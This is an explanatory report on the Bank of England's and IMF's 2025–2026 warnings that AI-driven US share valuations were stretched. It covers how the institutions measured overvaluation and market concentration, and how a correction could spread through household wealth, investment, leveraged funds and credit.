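# Central bank and IMF warnings about AI-driven market valuations in 2025

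## What the Bank of England and the IMF said in October 2025

In October 2025 the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that share prices, particularly those of companies working on artificial intelligence (AI), had climbed high enough to risk a sharp fall. Both compared the market with the dot-com boom, the rush into internet shares that ended in a crash in 2000. They judged that shares were expensive but did not predict whether or when prices would fall, and they treated disappointment with AI as one possible trigger among several. Many news outlets went further and reported an AI bubble that might soon burst.

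### The institutions and their powers

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, issued its warning through its Financial Policy Committee (FPC). *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) describes how the UK created the committee after the global financial crisis to watch for risks to the financial system as a whole. The committee usually meets four times a year, publishes a record of every meeting and produces a longer stability report twice a year, according to the Bank of England's *The financial system FAQs*.

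The FPC can give regulators binding directions, including on how much capital banks must hold against losses. It can also make "comply or explain" recommendations, and a regulator that declines to follow one must publicly explain why. The Bank of England's guide *Financial Policy Committee* gives limits on risky mortgages as an example. None of these powers applies to American share prices. When the risk comes from a foreign market, the FPC can make the British financial system more resilient and warn people about it.

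The IMF has 191 member countries. It lends to governments in difficulty, on conditions, and reviews and advises on its members' economies. It has no authority over stock exchanges or investors. Twice a year its staff write the *World Economic Outlook* (WEO), on growth and inflation, and the *Global Financial Stability Report* (GFSR), on markets and lenders. "The IMF warned" is therefore shorthand for a warning by its staff, who wrote in the preface to the GFSR (2025) that their analysis "should not be attributed to the IMF, its Executive Directors, or their national authorities". But the directors, who represent the member countries, took a similar view of share prices, acknowledging that stretched valuations had helped to keep risks elevated.

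The GFSR says its purpose is to help prevent crises by pointing to policies that reduce the risks. A public warning can work only if banks, funds and governments act on it. Reports with this purpose list dangers in good years as well as bad, so readers learn little from the existence of a warning and more from changes in wording between issues.

### Valuation, correction and risk premium

A share's valuation is its price relative to some measure of what it is worth, usually the company's profits, or earnings. If a company earns £5 a share and the share costs £100, buyers are paying 20 times earnings. Whether that is a good price depends largely on whether profits are about to grow or shrink. Officials call valuations "stretched" when they are high compared with history or a model of fair value. The US Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) similarly defines valuation pressures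 as prices that are "high relative to economic fundamentals or historical norms", and adds that such pressures may make outsized falls more likely.

A correction is a marked fall in prices after a rise. Traders often reserve the word for a drop of 10% or more, but the officials did not specify a size.

The risk premium is the extra return that investors demand for holding something risky instead of something safe. If a government bond pays 4% a year and investors expect 7% from shares, the premium is three percentage points. The more investors pay for the same profits, the lower their return, so high valuations usually come with a small risk premium.

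The officials mainly compared AI valuations to the dot-com boom. From about 1995, investors bid up the shares of internet companies, many of which had never made a profit. Prices crashed in 2000, and investors took heavy losses. The internet still went on to transform commerce, so officials can cite the episode to warn about share prices without doubting the technology.

### The statements in order

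In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), published on 8 October, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) wrote: "The risk of a sharp market correction has increased." It did not estimate the probability, timing or size of a correction. The committee said share valuations appeared stretched on "a number of measures", "particularly for technology companies focused on Artificial Intelligence", and that a handful of companies made up a record proportion of the US market. It said this combination left share markets "particularly exposed should expectations around the impact of AI become less optimistic".

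The committee said US share valuations were close to their dot-com peak when measured against past earnings, but high and still below that peak when measured against expected earnings.

It also saw "both downside and upside risks" to valuations, though it spelled out only the downside. AI might improve or spread more slowly than investors hoped, competition might reduce profits, or shortages of power, data or materials might hold the technology back. A conceptual breakthrough might also change how much infrastructure powerful AI needs. If developers learned to build such systems with far fewer data centres, shares in companies that expect revenue from building those centres could fall even as AI advanced.

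Two weeks later, on 24 October, *All chips in!* (2025), a short post by Bank of England staff, described the possible upside that had been missing. It said that AI "could have a transformational economic impact, which might justify these valuations", but that several factors made this uncertain.

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, gave her speech *Opportunity in a Time of Change* on the same day that the FPC published its record (Georgieva, 2025). Her main message was that the world economy was doing "better than feared, but worse than we need". She included valuations among the risks, saying they were "heading toward levels we saw during the bullishness about the internet" 25 years earlier. She said a sharp correction could "drag down world growth" and make life especially hard for developing countries.

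The IMF published its Global Financial Stability Report and World Economic Outlook on 14 October. In the first chapter of the Global Financial Stability Report, the IMF (2025) reported that, according to its models, the prices of risky assets were "well above fundamentals", "increasing the probability of disorderly corrections when adverse shocks occur". This warning, too, was conditional on a shock. The staff said they were more concerned about concentration, meaning the US market's dependence on a few very large companies. If those companies failed to earn the returns that investors expected, their shares would be vulnerable to a "sudden, sharp correction".

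Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, was more direct about AI in his foreword to the WEO, *An Unchanged Outlook Masks Complex Forces as the Policy Landscape Shifts* (2025). He saw "some parallels with the dot-com boom" and a risk that profits would fall short of high expectations, "as often happens when new general-purpose technologies are introduced". He also said AI might help the world economy grow more than the IMF forecast.

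Georgieva returned to the subject on 17 October in her speech to the annual meetings, *Resilience in a World of Uncertainty* (IMF, 2025). She called the potential of AI "genuine" but said that optimism about it "risks becoming complacency". She described financial markets' response to great new technologies, from the railways onward, as "a story of overestimation and market correction". This comes closer than any other October statement to saying that investors had got AI wrong, though she argued from history and gave no estimate.

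The agreement between the two institutions is weaker evidence than it looks, because both were judging the same prices by similar measures. The market data in the IMF's charts on share valuations run to 2 October, the day the Bank's Financial Policy Committee met.

### AI among the other risks

Both warnings also covered risks other than AI. The FPC began its judgements with geopolitical tension, the fragmentation of trade and pressure on government debt. After discussing AI, it turned to lending and the recent defaults of two US companies in the car industry, whose financing had involved heavy borrowing, weak checks by lenders and opaque structures. The committee then cited forecasts that public debt worldwide would rise from 92.3% of annual output in 2024 to 99.6% by 2030, and noted political deadlock over budgets in France and Japan. It added that the effects of US tariffs had not yet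 fully come through.

The committee then discussed the independence of the Federal Reserve. President Donald Trump had been pressing the US central bank to cut interest rates and had tried to dismiss one of its policymakers. The FPC wrote that if investors doubted the Federal Reserve could still set policy freely, the prices of dollar assets, including US government bonds, might shift sharply.

The FPC thought a sudden correction could follow "should any of these risks crystallise", so a bond-market scare or new tariffs might bring down expensive AI shares even without bad news about AI. High valuations would make the fall worse, whatever caused it.

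The IMF gave AI less prominence in the GFSR than in the WEO. The GFSR focused mainly on the high prices of risky assets, the growth of government debt, and the ties between banks and nonbank financial institutions such as hedge funds and private credit funds. It discussed AI in the pages on share prices but not in the summary box that opens the main chapter. In the WEO foreword, Gourinchas listed the AI boom first among four risks, ahead of China's weak prospects, strained public finances, and political pressure on central banks.

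### The headlines

The FPC used the word "bubble" twice in its record, both times about the dot-com years. People generally call a rise a bubble when prices are higher than anything the assets could plausibly earn would justify, so they have to fall. Describing valuations as "stretched" leaves open the chance that earnings will catch up.

Much of the press added the word "bubble" to the Bank's warning. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI-Driven Market Bubble Risk* (2025), an entry in its AI incidents monitor, gathers dozens of headlines from 8 to 10 October. CNBC reported that the Bank had warned of a correction "if AI bubble bursts". TechRadar wrote "when AI bubble bursts", Digit described the bubble as "Ready to Burst", and Futurism announced an "Impending AI Disaster". In the trade press, Central Banking's *BoE warns of AI bubble in equity markets* (2025) said the FPC had warned that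 a bubble "may be forming".

Other reports suggested that a fall could come soon, although neither the FPC nor Georgieva had said when one might happen. Semafor's *Bank of England warns of potential AI bubble* (2025) reported that a correction "could be approaching". Bloomberg's preview of the IMF meetings, *Stock Bubble Dread Grips Central Bankers in Washington* (2025), described a chorus of warnings that an AI bubble "might burst before long".

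The headline on Lichtenberg (2025), *Bank of England on AI mania*, in Fortune, was misleading in a subtler way. It called stock valuations "comparable to the peak of the dotcom bubble", but the FPC had said this only about the measure based on past earnings and had said the opposite about the other measure.

Some coverage stayed close to the text. Reuters' *Markets face 'sharp correction' if mood sours on AI or Fed freedom* (2025) kept the warning conditional, gave the Federal Reserve as much prominence as AI and reported both measures. It also called the statement the Bank's "sharpest warning to date" of a slump set off by AI. That seems fair, and it is a reason not to blame the press for everything, since the committee itself chose the dot-com comparison and must have known how it would read.

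### The capital buffer

The FPC kept the countercyclical capital buffer, its main tool for bank capital, at 2% on the same day that it judged a correction more likely. Capital is the money that a bank's shareholders have put in or left in, and it takes the first losses when loans go bad. The buffer is added to the ordinary capital requirement. The FPC can raise it as risks build up and cut it in a downturn, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. At 2%, a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted UK loans must hold £2 billion of capital in this buffer.

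Leaving the buffer at 2% was consistent with the committee's warning, because the buffer responds to possible losses on banks' UK business, and most of the danger in AI shares lay in the US market. The FPC judged that British households and companies were resilient in aggregate, and that banks could support them even if conditions turned out "substantially worse than expected". It regarded 2% as a neutral setting that already gave banks capital to draw on. Raising the buffer would not have affected American share prices, and it might have restricted lending in Britain.

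The decision implies that the FPC did not think the greater risk of a correction had left British banks short of capital. The buffer does not apply to funds and other nonbanks, where the committee saw weaknesses that could amplify a fall, so the decision implies much less about them.

### Other central banks in late 2025

The European Central Bank (ECB) and the US Federal Reserve both found shares expensive in November 2025. In its *Financial Stability Review, November 2025* (2025), the ECB warned of sharp price adjustments but distinguished the hyperscalers, the technology companies that build and run the biggest data centres, from the unprofitable firms of 2000. It thought the hyperscalers' high margins, strong earnings growth, low debt and businesses beyond AI went some way to "explaining their high current valuations". The ECB had been readier to speak of a bubble a year earlier, when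 it raised the possibility of an AI-related asset price bubble, according to investingLive's *ECB sounds warning on "bubble" in AI stocks* (2024). In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Federal Reserve found share prices near the high end of their historical range relative to earnings, and the risk premium on shares well below average. The report's overview mentioned AI only through a survey of 23 market contacts. Some 30% of them, or about seven people, named AI as a potential shock over the next 12 to 18 months, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). The Federal Reserve cautioned that the survey did not represent its own views.

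## How overvalued the officials thought shares were

The officials agreed that US shares were expensive, but one measure put their valuation near its dot-com peak, while the IMF's model put their prices only about 10% above fair value. Much of the difference comes from which profits the officials compared prices with.

### Past profits and expected profits

The FPC used two versions of the price-to-earnings ratio. The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) divides today's price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, so that a single recession or boom year doesn't distort the result. The forward price-to-earnings ratio (forward P/E) divides the price by the earnings analysts expect over the next 12 months.

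The inverse of either ratio is an earnings yield, which is profit as a percentage of price. The yield is low when the price is high relative to profit. At a forward P/E of 25, investors pay $25 for each dollar of expected annual profit, so the earnings yield is 1 ÷ 25, or 4%.

The Bank of England committee based its comparison with the dot-com peak on the CAPE earnings yield for US shares, which was close to its lowest level in 25 years. The forward P/E of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, was 25, still below its dot-com level.

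Both readings can be right when profits are growing fast. Suppose two companies each trade at 25 times next year's expected profit. If one has increased its profits by 3% a year after inflation for a decade and the other by 15%, their CAPEs are about 29 and 50. The second company looks much more expensive on CAPE because its profits ten years ago were so small.

The largest technology companies look more like the second company, and the FPC attributed part of the rise in share prices to their strong profits in the second quarter of 2025. If those profits last, CAPE made the market look more expensive than it was. The forward P/E can make the market look cheaper than it is, because it relies on forecasts. If profits turned out 20% lower than analysts expected, investors who thought they were paying 25 times earnings would have paid about 31 times.

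### The IMF's fair-value model

Neither ratio shows what the right price would be. In the GFSR, IMF staff first compared the S&P 500's forward P/E with its own history and found it at about the 96th percentile since 1990, meaning that it had been lower about 96% of the time. But the economy and the stock market had changed a lot since 1990, so the staff also estimated what ratio current conditions would justify.

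Their model extends an earlier one, which Antoshin, Deghi and colleagues (2019), in *Technical Note on Asset Valuation Models*, derived from a standard formula. A share is worth the dividends it will pay, discounted for the return that investors require:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (long-term interest rate + equity risk premium − dividend growth)

The equity risk premium is the risk premium on shares. The long-term interest rate has two parts: the short-term rates that investors expect, and a term premium for tying up money for longer. The note assumes that expected short-term rates roughly equal the growth rate of dividends, so the two cancel out:

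price = next year's dividend ÷ (term premium + equity risk premium)

Small changes in the premiums have a large effect on a share's estimated value. If a share will pay $5 and the two premiums add up to 5%, it is worth $100. If they add up to 5.5%, it is worth about $91. Two people who differ by half a percentage point on the return investors should demand can therefore disagree about whether a $100 share is fairly priced or 10% too expensive.

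Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so the 2019 model for US shares uses stand-ins:

- For dividends, it uses analysts' average forecasts of earnings over the next 12 or 18 months.
- For the equity risk premium, it uses the spread of those forecasts, on the reasoning that more disagreement means more risk.
- For the term premium, it uses the gap between the yields on long-term and three-month government debt.

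The staff then ran a regression, a statistical method that finds the combination of these inputs that best matches past share prices. The estimated misalignment is the part of the price that the inputs do not account for. A positive figure means shares are overvalued.

For the 2025 version, the staff repeatedly drew random samples from the previous five years of weekly data and estimated the model with different combinations of inputs, producing 3,600 estimates of fair value for each week. They averaged the estimates, giving more weight to versions of the model that fitted the data better, and compared the result with the actual forward P/E. Fair value was at about the 81st percentile. Even on the IMF's own model, then, expected profits and the other inputs justified most of the market's high valuation.

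### What "10%" means

The IMF's published figures seem inconsistent. The GFSR put overvaluation at "about 10 percentage points", but the 96th and 81st percentiles are 15 points apart. IMF staff told reporters that global shares were overvalued by about 10 percent, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025), although the chapter's model covers only the S&P 500. One of the chapter's charts has an axis in percentile points, but its note defines the same gap as a percent difference.

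The most likely reading is that US shares cost about 10% more than was justified under the model. The chart's note and the briefing both support this, and Antoshin and colleagues also expressed misalignment as a percentage of the price. A 10% gap in price can be consistent with a gap of 15 percentile points, because percentiles show how readings rank, not how far apart they are. If past readings lie close together, a small rise in the P/E moves it up many places. "Percentage points" would then be a loose way of writing "percent". But the chapter does not show the conversion, so the 10% is best treated as approximate.

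If the FPC's forward P/E of 25 was 10% too high, fair value would be about 23, and prices would have to fall by about 9%. That is slightly less than the 10% drop that traders usually call a correction. The "disorderly corrections" in the GFSR would therefore need a further cause, such as worse prospects for profits or panic selling. At the briefing, the staff said stretched prices were more sensitive to bad news. They gave the example of April 2025, when the US announced new tariffs and shares fell steeply for two days but later recovered.

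The model could easily have understated how overvalued shares were. It uses analysts' profit forecasts as an input, so it cannot show whether they are too optimistic about AI. Optimistic forecasts raise its estimate of fair value. If analysts all share the same optimism, their forecasts will also be close together, which counts as low risk in the model and raises the estimate further. The model also uses a five-year window, so a market that had been too expensive for all five years would look close to normal.

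The model could also have overstated how overvalued shares were. The earnings forecasts in the 2019 version extend at most 18 months ahead. If AI raises profits mainly after that, investors may be right to pay more than the model's estimate of fair value.

The model's past estimates are a poor guide to later share prices. Antoshin and colleagues estimated that US shares were about 15% overvalued in September 2019, a larger gap than in 2025. The IMF changed the model between the two dates, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The S&P 500 more than doubled in the six years after September 2019, despite a crash at the start of the pandemic.

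### Dependence on a few companies

The GFSR treated concentration as a greater concern than the 10% gap. The Magnificent 7 (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up 33% of the S&P 500 by value. The information technology sector made up 35%, about the same as in the dot-com boom, but far fewer companies dominated the index this time. The FPC said the five largest companies made up close to 30%, the largest share in the past 50 years.

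The IMF measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists also use to judge whether a few companies dominate an industry. It is the sum of the squares of each company's share of the total. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the "effective" number of stocks, which is the number of equally sized companies that would be just as concentrated. A stock index of 500 equally sized companies has 500 effective stocks.

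Suppose seven companies of equal size make up 33% of an index, and 493 others, also equal in size, make up the remaining 67%. Each of the seven has a weight of about 4.7%, and each of the others about 0.14%. The squares of all 500 weights add up to about 0.0165, and 1 ÷ 0.0165 is about 61. An investor who holds the whole index is therefore about as diversified as one who holds equal amounts of 61 companies' shares.

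The real figure must be lower, because companies within each group differ in size, which increases the sum of squares. If the top five hold 30%, the effective number is at most about 53.

The IMF also divided the effective number by the number of companies in each index to compare countries. On this measure, concentration in the S&P 500 had risen by about 20 percentage points in a decade, which means a loss of about 100 effective stocks. Concentration in the main share indices of the euro area, Japan, Britain and China had changed far less.

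If the seven companies, which make up 33% of the index, fall by 30% and all other shares stay flat, someone who owns the whole index loses about 10%. The other 493 companies would all have to fall by about 15% to cause the same loss on their own. In practice, other shares would probably fall too, since many of those companies supply the AI boom or have benefited from the same optimism.

Concentration does not show that shares are overvalued. If seven companies earn a third of all profits, it is reasonable for them to make up a third of the market. But concentration does mean that a mistake about those seven companies would affect almost everyone who invests in US shares, including people who thought an index fund had spread their risk.

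### The argument from profits

The main argument against alarm is that the leading AI companies make a lot of money. Bloomingbit's *AI boom poses risk of 'sudden stock market correction'*, a Korean report on the October 2025 warnings, cited Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chip maker Nvidia. Huang argued that the hyperscalers were financially much healthier than dot-com start-ups such as Pets.com, whose shares fell below $1 within nine months of listing. The GFSR gives this view some support, reporting that analysts cut their profit-margin forecasts for most large US companies during 2025 but raised them for the Magnificent 7.

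Huang had a financial interest in the matter, since the hyperscalers are Nvidia's customers. Strong profits also make a company less likely to go bankrupt, but investors can still pay too much for its shares, which was the officials' concern. The forward P/E already takes expected profits into account, including the AI companies' large earnings, and the IMF still found it at the 96th percentile.

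Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, said that AI was not a threat to financial stability, Bloomingbit reported. She said it was closer to a "good bubble" because the money was paying for innovation, and society would benefit from what early investors had built even if they did not get all the returns they hoped for. Shares could still be too expensive on this view, but Daly disagreed with the more worried officials about how much harm a fall would do.

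In January 2026 the IMF pointed out that AI companies' profits could depend heavily on how long they assume their chips will last. When a company buys equipment, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, rather than deducting the whole cost from that year's profit. This is called depreciation.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion earns $50 billion a year before depreciation and has bought $60 billion of chips. If it spreads the cost over six years, it deducts $10 billion a year and reports a profit of $40 billion, which gives a price-to-earnings (P/E) ratio of 25. If the chips last only three years, it deducts $20 billion a year, its profit falls to $30 billion and its P/E rises to 33. Faster progress in chip design could therefore make AI shares look more expensive by making older chips obsolete sooner.

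### The estimates of 2026

In a January 2026 analysis, the IMF estimated that the potential overvaluation of the broad US share index was "only about half" what it had been in the dot-com years. Share prices had risen about as fast relative to the size of the economy in both periods, but price-to-earnings ratios had risen less this time because companies were earning more. This partly supports the argument from profits.

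The IMF did not say how overvalued shares were in either the AI boom or the dot-com boom. If it used the same model as in October 2025 and still found shares about 10% overvalued, the dot-com figure would have been about 20%. The S&P 500 lost roughly half its value between 2000 and 2002. On those assumptions, the fall was more than twice the estimated overvaluation, so shares could also fall by more than the lower estimate for the AI boom.

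According to the same analysis, the total value of the US stock market grew from 132% of annual economic output in 2001 to 226% in 2026. This comparison is a crude guide to whether shares are expensive, because large American companies earn much of their profit abroad and prices in 2001 were already well below their peak. It is more useful for showing how much people have at stake. A 10% fall from the 2026 level would wipe out wealth equal to almost 23% of a year's output. In 2001, a loss of that share of output would have required a fall of about 17%.

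By October 2026 the IMF was giving more weight to profits, though it still considered AI shares expensive. That month's GFSR listed the high valuations of AI-related assets among the main risks to financial markets, according to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026) reported the IMF's view that the core AI companies had been profitable so far, and that this had eased the pressure on valuations. The danger was that the profits might weaken or prove short-lived.

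In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an IMF blog post about the report, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) likewise described the AI companies' earnings growth as exceptional. They did not update the 10% overvaluation estimate from a year earlier, but they warned that some revenue forecasts depended on deals in which AI companies finance one another, so trouble at one company could lower the expected earnings of others.

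Vamvakidis and Wu also described how AI shares could become overvalued even if AI did not disappoint. Government bond yields had been rising, and investors who can earn more from safe bonds will pay less today for profits that are years away. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $68 now at an interest rate of 4%, but about $61, or 9% less, at 5%.

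## How a fall in AI shares could harm the economy

A fall in AI shares would harm the wider economy if shareholders spent less, companies invested less, indebted investors had to sell other assets, or lenders became more cautious. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall, combined with tighter financial conditions, would reduce world output that year by about 0.4%. It said a deeper fall would reduce output more but gave no figure. AI companies have borrowed heavily since the warnings of October 2025, so lenders are now more likely to share the losses.

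### What could set off a fall

In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee listed possible triggers for a fall in AI share prices, including disappointing progress, supply shortages, stronger competition and breakthroughs that reduce the need for data centres. These events could cause the same fall in prices but have very different effects on the economy. If AI disappoints, the rest of the economy misses out on productivity gains, whereas competition or a breakthrough that makes AI cheaper would benefit the businesses that use it.

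In *All chips in!*, Bank of England staff said that AI companies might attract many users but not make enough money from them. They thought electricity supply was the most likely bottleneck. They also gave an example of how a technical advance can hurt AI shares. When the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a reasoning model in January 2025, shares fell in many of the companies that supply AI's infrastructure. The model led investors to question the belief those companies depend on, that better AI will keep requiring far more computing power.

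The staff used a JP Morgan list of 30 AI stocks, whose combined share of the S&P 500's value rose from about 26% in late 2022 to 44% in October 2025. The list includes utilities and property companies as well as technology firms, so a loss of faith in AI would hit some shares that few people think of as AI investments.

### Household wealth and spending

People tend to spend less when their shares or pension funds lose value and more when they gain, which economists call the wealth effect. Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, told Reuters on 14 October 2025, in an interview carried by Carrier Management, that gains on AI shares were already increasing consumer spending and adding to inflation, as gains on internet shares had in the late 1990s.

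The IMF warned in January 2026 that even a modest correction could noticeably reduce consumption, because the stock market had grown so much relative to the economy. A 10% fall in US shares would remove paper wealth equal to 22.6% of annual output, compared with 13.2% at the 2001 ratio of share values to output.

The IMF did not say how much spending would fall for each dollar lost. If, for illustration, shareholders cut their annual spending by three cents per dollar, the 10% fall would reduce spending by about 0.7% of US output, compared with 0.4% at the 2001 ratio. The 0.7% figure would be about 0.5% if they cut two cents per dollar, and 1.1% if they cut five.

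Some of that spending would be lost outside the United States, because foreigners own part of the US market. If they owned a fifth of it, American shareholders would cut their spending by about 0.5% of US output under the three-cent assumption, and the rest of the cut would be spread across other countries. The IMF reported in its October 2025 GFSR that foreign holdings of US securities, including bonds as well as shares, rose from $16 trillion in 2015 to $31 trillion in 2024.

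In December 2025 the Bank of England warned that a sharp fall in share prices could reduce British households' wealth, The Edge Singapore reported. Britain's FTSE 100 index depends relatively little on AI companies, so much of the loss would probably come from foreign shares held by pension and investment funds.

A brief fall would do less damage than these sums imply. People may not change their spending much if prices recover within weeks, as they did after the tariff announcements of April 2025.

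### Investment

AI companies would probably build less if their shares fell, because they would find it harder to raise money and have more reason to doubt that new data centres would be profitable. The IMF's *A New Global Economic Landscape Slowly Takes Shape* (2025), the first chapter of the October *World Economic Outlook*, warned that the drop in total investment "could be rather sharp". US spending on equipment and intellectual property, including AI, surged in the second quarter of 2025 and masked weaker investment elsewhere in the economy.

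The direct effect of lower AI investment looked fairly small at the time. Gourinchas said AI-related investment had increased by less than 0.4% of US output since 2022, compared with 1.2% during the dot-com boom between 1995 and 2000. If AI investment had fallen back to its 2022 share of the economy, the direct loss would have been less than 0.4% of output, and Asian suppliers of chips and other equipment would have borne some of it.

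By January 2026, according to the IMF, investment in information technology had risen to its highest share of US output since 2001. This measure is broader than the one Gourinchas used because it includes ordinary computers and software, much of which companies would buy even without an AI boom. But the IMF also said that the rise had accelerated markedly only in 2025, so his figure was already becoming outdated.

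According to Bank of England staff, the dot-com crash contributed to a mild US recession in 2001, which was caused mainly by falling business investment. The IMF's World Economic Outlook said that a bust could also slow the recovery. If too much money has gone into a few companies and industries, workers and capital have to move elsewhere before growth can resume.

### Forced selling by indebted investors

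Investors who have borrowed to buy shares may have to sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of shares with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of loans, so its holdings are worth five times its own money. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $90 million, but the fund still owes $80 million. Its own money has halved to $10 million, and its holdings are now worth nine times that. To get back to five times, it must sell $40 million of shares, which pushes prices down further and may force other funds to sell.

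Regulators may not see this borrowing until it causes trouble. Bank of England staff cited Archegos Capital Management, an investment firm that collapsed in March 2021. Archegos had used contracts with banks to make leveraged bets on technology shares. When it could not meet the banks' demands for more collateral, the banks were also exposed to losses.

In July 2026 the Bank of England reported a "substantial increase in the use of leverage in equity markets" since the previous December. That autumn, hedge funds amplified large swings in AI shares as they reduced their borrowing, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank found little effect on other markets but warned that in a more severe shock, investors who lost money on shares might also sell government bonds.

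The UK government bond market is particularly vulnerable to a fall in AI shares. According to the Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, hedge funds had borrowed close to £100 billion against UK government bonds, and a small number of funds accounted for more than 90% of the net borrowing. Lenders often advanced nearly the full value of the bonds for very short periods. A fund that could not renew its loans would have to sell its bonds quickly, which would push up bond yields and could raise the cost of mortgages and company loans. By November 2026 this borrowing had declined somewhat, and the market was working well.

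### Tighter credit

According to *All chips in!*, banks are exposed to AI through loans to AI companies and through loans to private credit funds and other investors that hold AI assets. If AI borrowers default, a bank can therefore lose money even if it never lent to them. Banks that have lost money, or are unsure where the losses are, may charge more for loans or make fewer of them.

Companies that need to replace old loans would feel this first. In December 2025 the Bank noted that much of riskier British borrowers' debt, including private credit, would come due within a few years. A company with no connection to AI could be in trouble if it had to refinance just after a crash.

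The main evidence that British banks could keep lending comes from the Bank's 2025 stress test, which modelled a deep worldwide recession. The banks' main capital measure fell from 14.5% of risk-weighted assets to 11.0%, and no bank had to strengthen its position. This suggests the banks could absorb large losses, but the test did not simulate an AI crash. Its scenario began with a shock to the supply of goods, and central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation. The test also provides little evidence about private credit, which the Bank said had never been through a broad economic downturn at its current size.

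### The IMF's scenarios

In a box in its October 2025 World Economic Outlook, the IMF modelled the effects of several shocks at once on the world economy. In scenario A, world output in 2026 is 1.2% lower than in the main forecast, which would reduce growth from 3.1% to about 1.9%. The IMF put the chance of growth below 2%, from any cause, at about one in four.

AI accounts for only a small part of scenario A:

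| Shock | Main assumptions | Effect on world output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | US tariffs rise by a further 10 percentage points on average and disrupt supply chains | −0.3% |
| Inflation expectations | People in most countries expect higher inflation | −0.3% |
| Government bond yields and financial conditions | Governments and companies pay more to borrow, and US shares fall modestly | −0.6% |
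| Demand for US assets | Foreign investors require a higher return to hold them | Varies by region |
| All together | | −1.2% |

The AI correction is one reason for the "modest decline" in US shares in the third row. That row also includes a rise of one percentage point in long-term government borrowing costs and a rise of half a point or more in what companies pay to borrow compared with governments. The AI correction alone must therefore account for less than 0.6%, and probably much less. Most of the 1.2% comes from tariffs, inflation and higher borrowing costs, so it is not an estimate of the effect of an AI crash.

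In January 2026 the IMF estimated from the same exercise that a moderate correction in AI shares, together with tighter financial conditions, would reduce world growth by 0.4 percentage points, from the 3.3% then forecast to 2.9%. This estimate probably corresponds to the third row without the higher government bond yields, although the IMF did not show the calculation. The IMF said the losses would be larger if technology investment fell more sharply, AI raised productivity less than expected or shares fell further.

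Scenario B describes better outcomes, including larger benefits from AI, which raise world output by about 0.3% in 2026 and 1.4% in the long run as businesses adopt the technology. The IMF assumed that AI would raise productivity by 0.8% over ten years, a figure it placed at the low end of existing estimates.

The potential loss and gain for 2026 are about the same size, but the gain is much larger over a longer period because the tighter financial conditions in scenario A last only two years. The IMF did not say which was more likely. Both could happen, since AI might still make the economy more productive after a crash in shares, as the internet did after 2000.

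### The dispute over debt

On the day the IMF published the WEO, Gourinchas's account of how companies were paying for the AI boom differed from the one in the report's first chapter. He told Reuters that the boom was "not financed by debt" and that technology companies were spending their own cash, so a crash would hurt shareholders but would not necessarily damage banks. He thought a dot-com-style bust was possible but unlikely to cause a systemic crisis. He said investors might become more cautious in general and put nonbank lenders under stress, but this was "not a direct link".

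The WEO chapter, by contrast, warned that a bust could be as severe as the dot-com crash, partly because private credit was "funding much of the industry's expansion".

The two accounts differ less about the likely damage than they seem to. The dot-com crash was followed by a shallow recession and no banking crisis, so an AI bust could be as severe as the dot-com crash without being systemic. The accounts do contradict each other about debt. This matters because shareholders bear the loss when a company spends its own cash badly, but if it has borrowed the money, its lenders may lose too and may then lend less to everyone else.

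Gourinchas was more accurate about the money already spent. Ten days later, Bank of England staff wrote that the largest technology companies had mostly paid for AI infrastructure from their own cash flow, and that the boom had been "primarily an equity story up until this year". The WEO chapter was closer to forecasts of later spending. The staff cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI infrastructure would cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, with outside investors and lenders providing $1.5 trillion. Private credit would provide $800 billion of that, still only about 28% of the total cost.

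By January 2026 the IMF was reporting that debt financing was "becoming more prevalent". It also said that many important AI companies were not listed on the stock market, and that their borrowing could cause problems that had not arisen in the dot-com years.

### How much AI companies have borrowed

The Bank of England's December 2025 report cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. About half of the money would come from outside sources, mostly as debt, which implies at least $1.25 trillion of borrowing. These were forecasts, and companies might still cancel the construction. But investors were already worried about some of the borrowers. The Edge Singapore reported that the Bank saw early warning signs in the market for credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, for companies relying on debt to pay for AI.

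A year later, the Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, Morningstar reported. That was about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Including chip makers and data-centre operators, the sector was borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including Britain.

The Bank also estimated that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), the total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt already issued. The companies may not have to pay the full amount, because a guarantee costs nothing unless someone else fails to pay, and a company may be able to renegotiate an order for chips.

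Some of these commitments can still pass losses on to lenders. A hyperscaler that needs a data centre can have a separate company borrow the money, build the centre and lease it to the hyperscaler. The loan appears in the separate company's accounts, but the lender relies on the hyperscaler's rent and perhaps its guarantee. If demand for AI falls and the hyperscaler gives up the lease when the terms allow, the lender is left with a claim on a half-used building. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the loss each side would bear.

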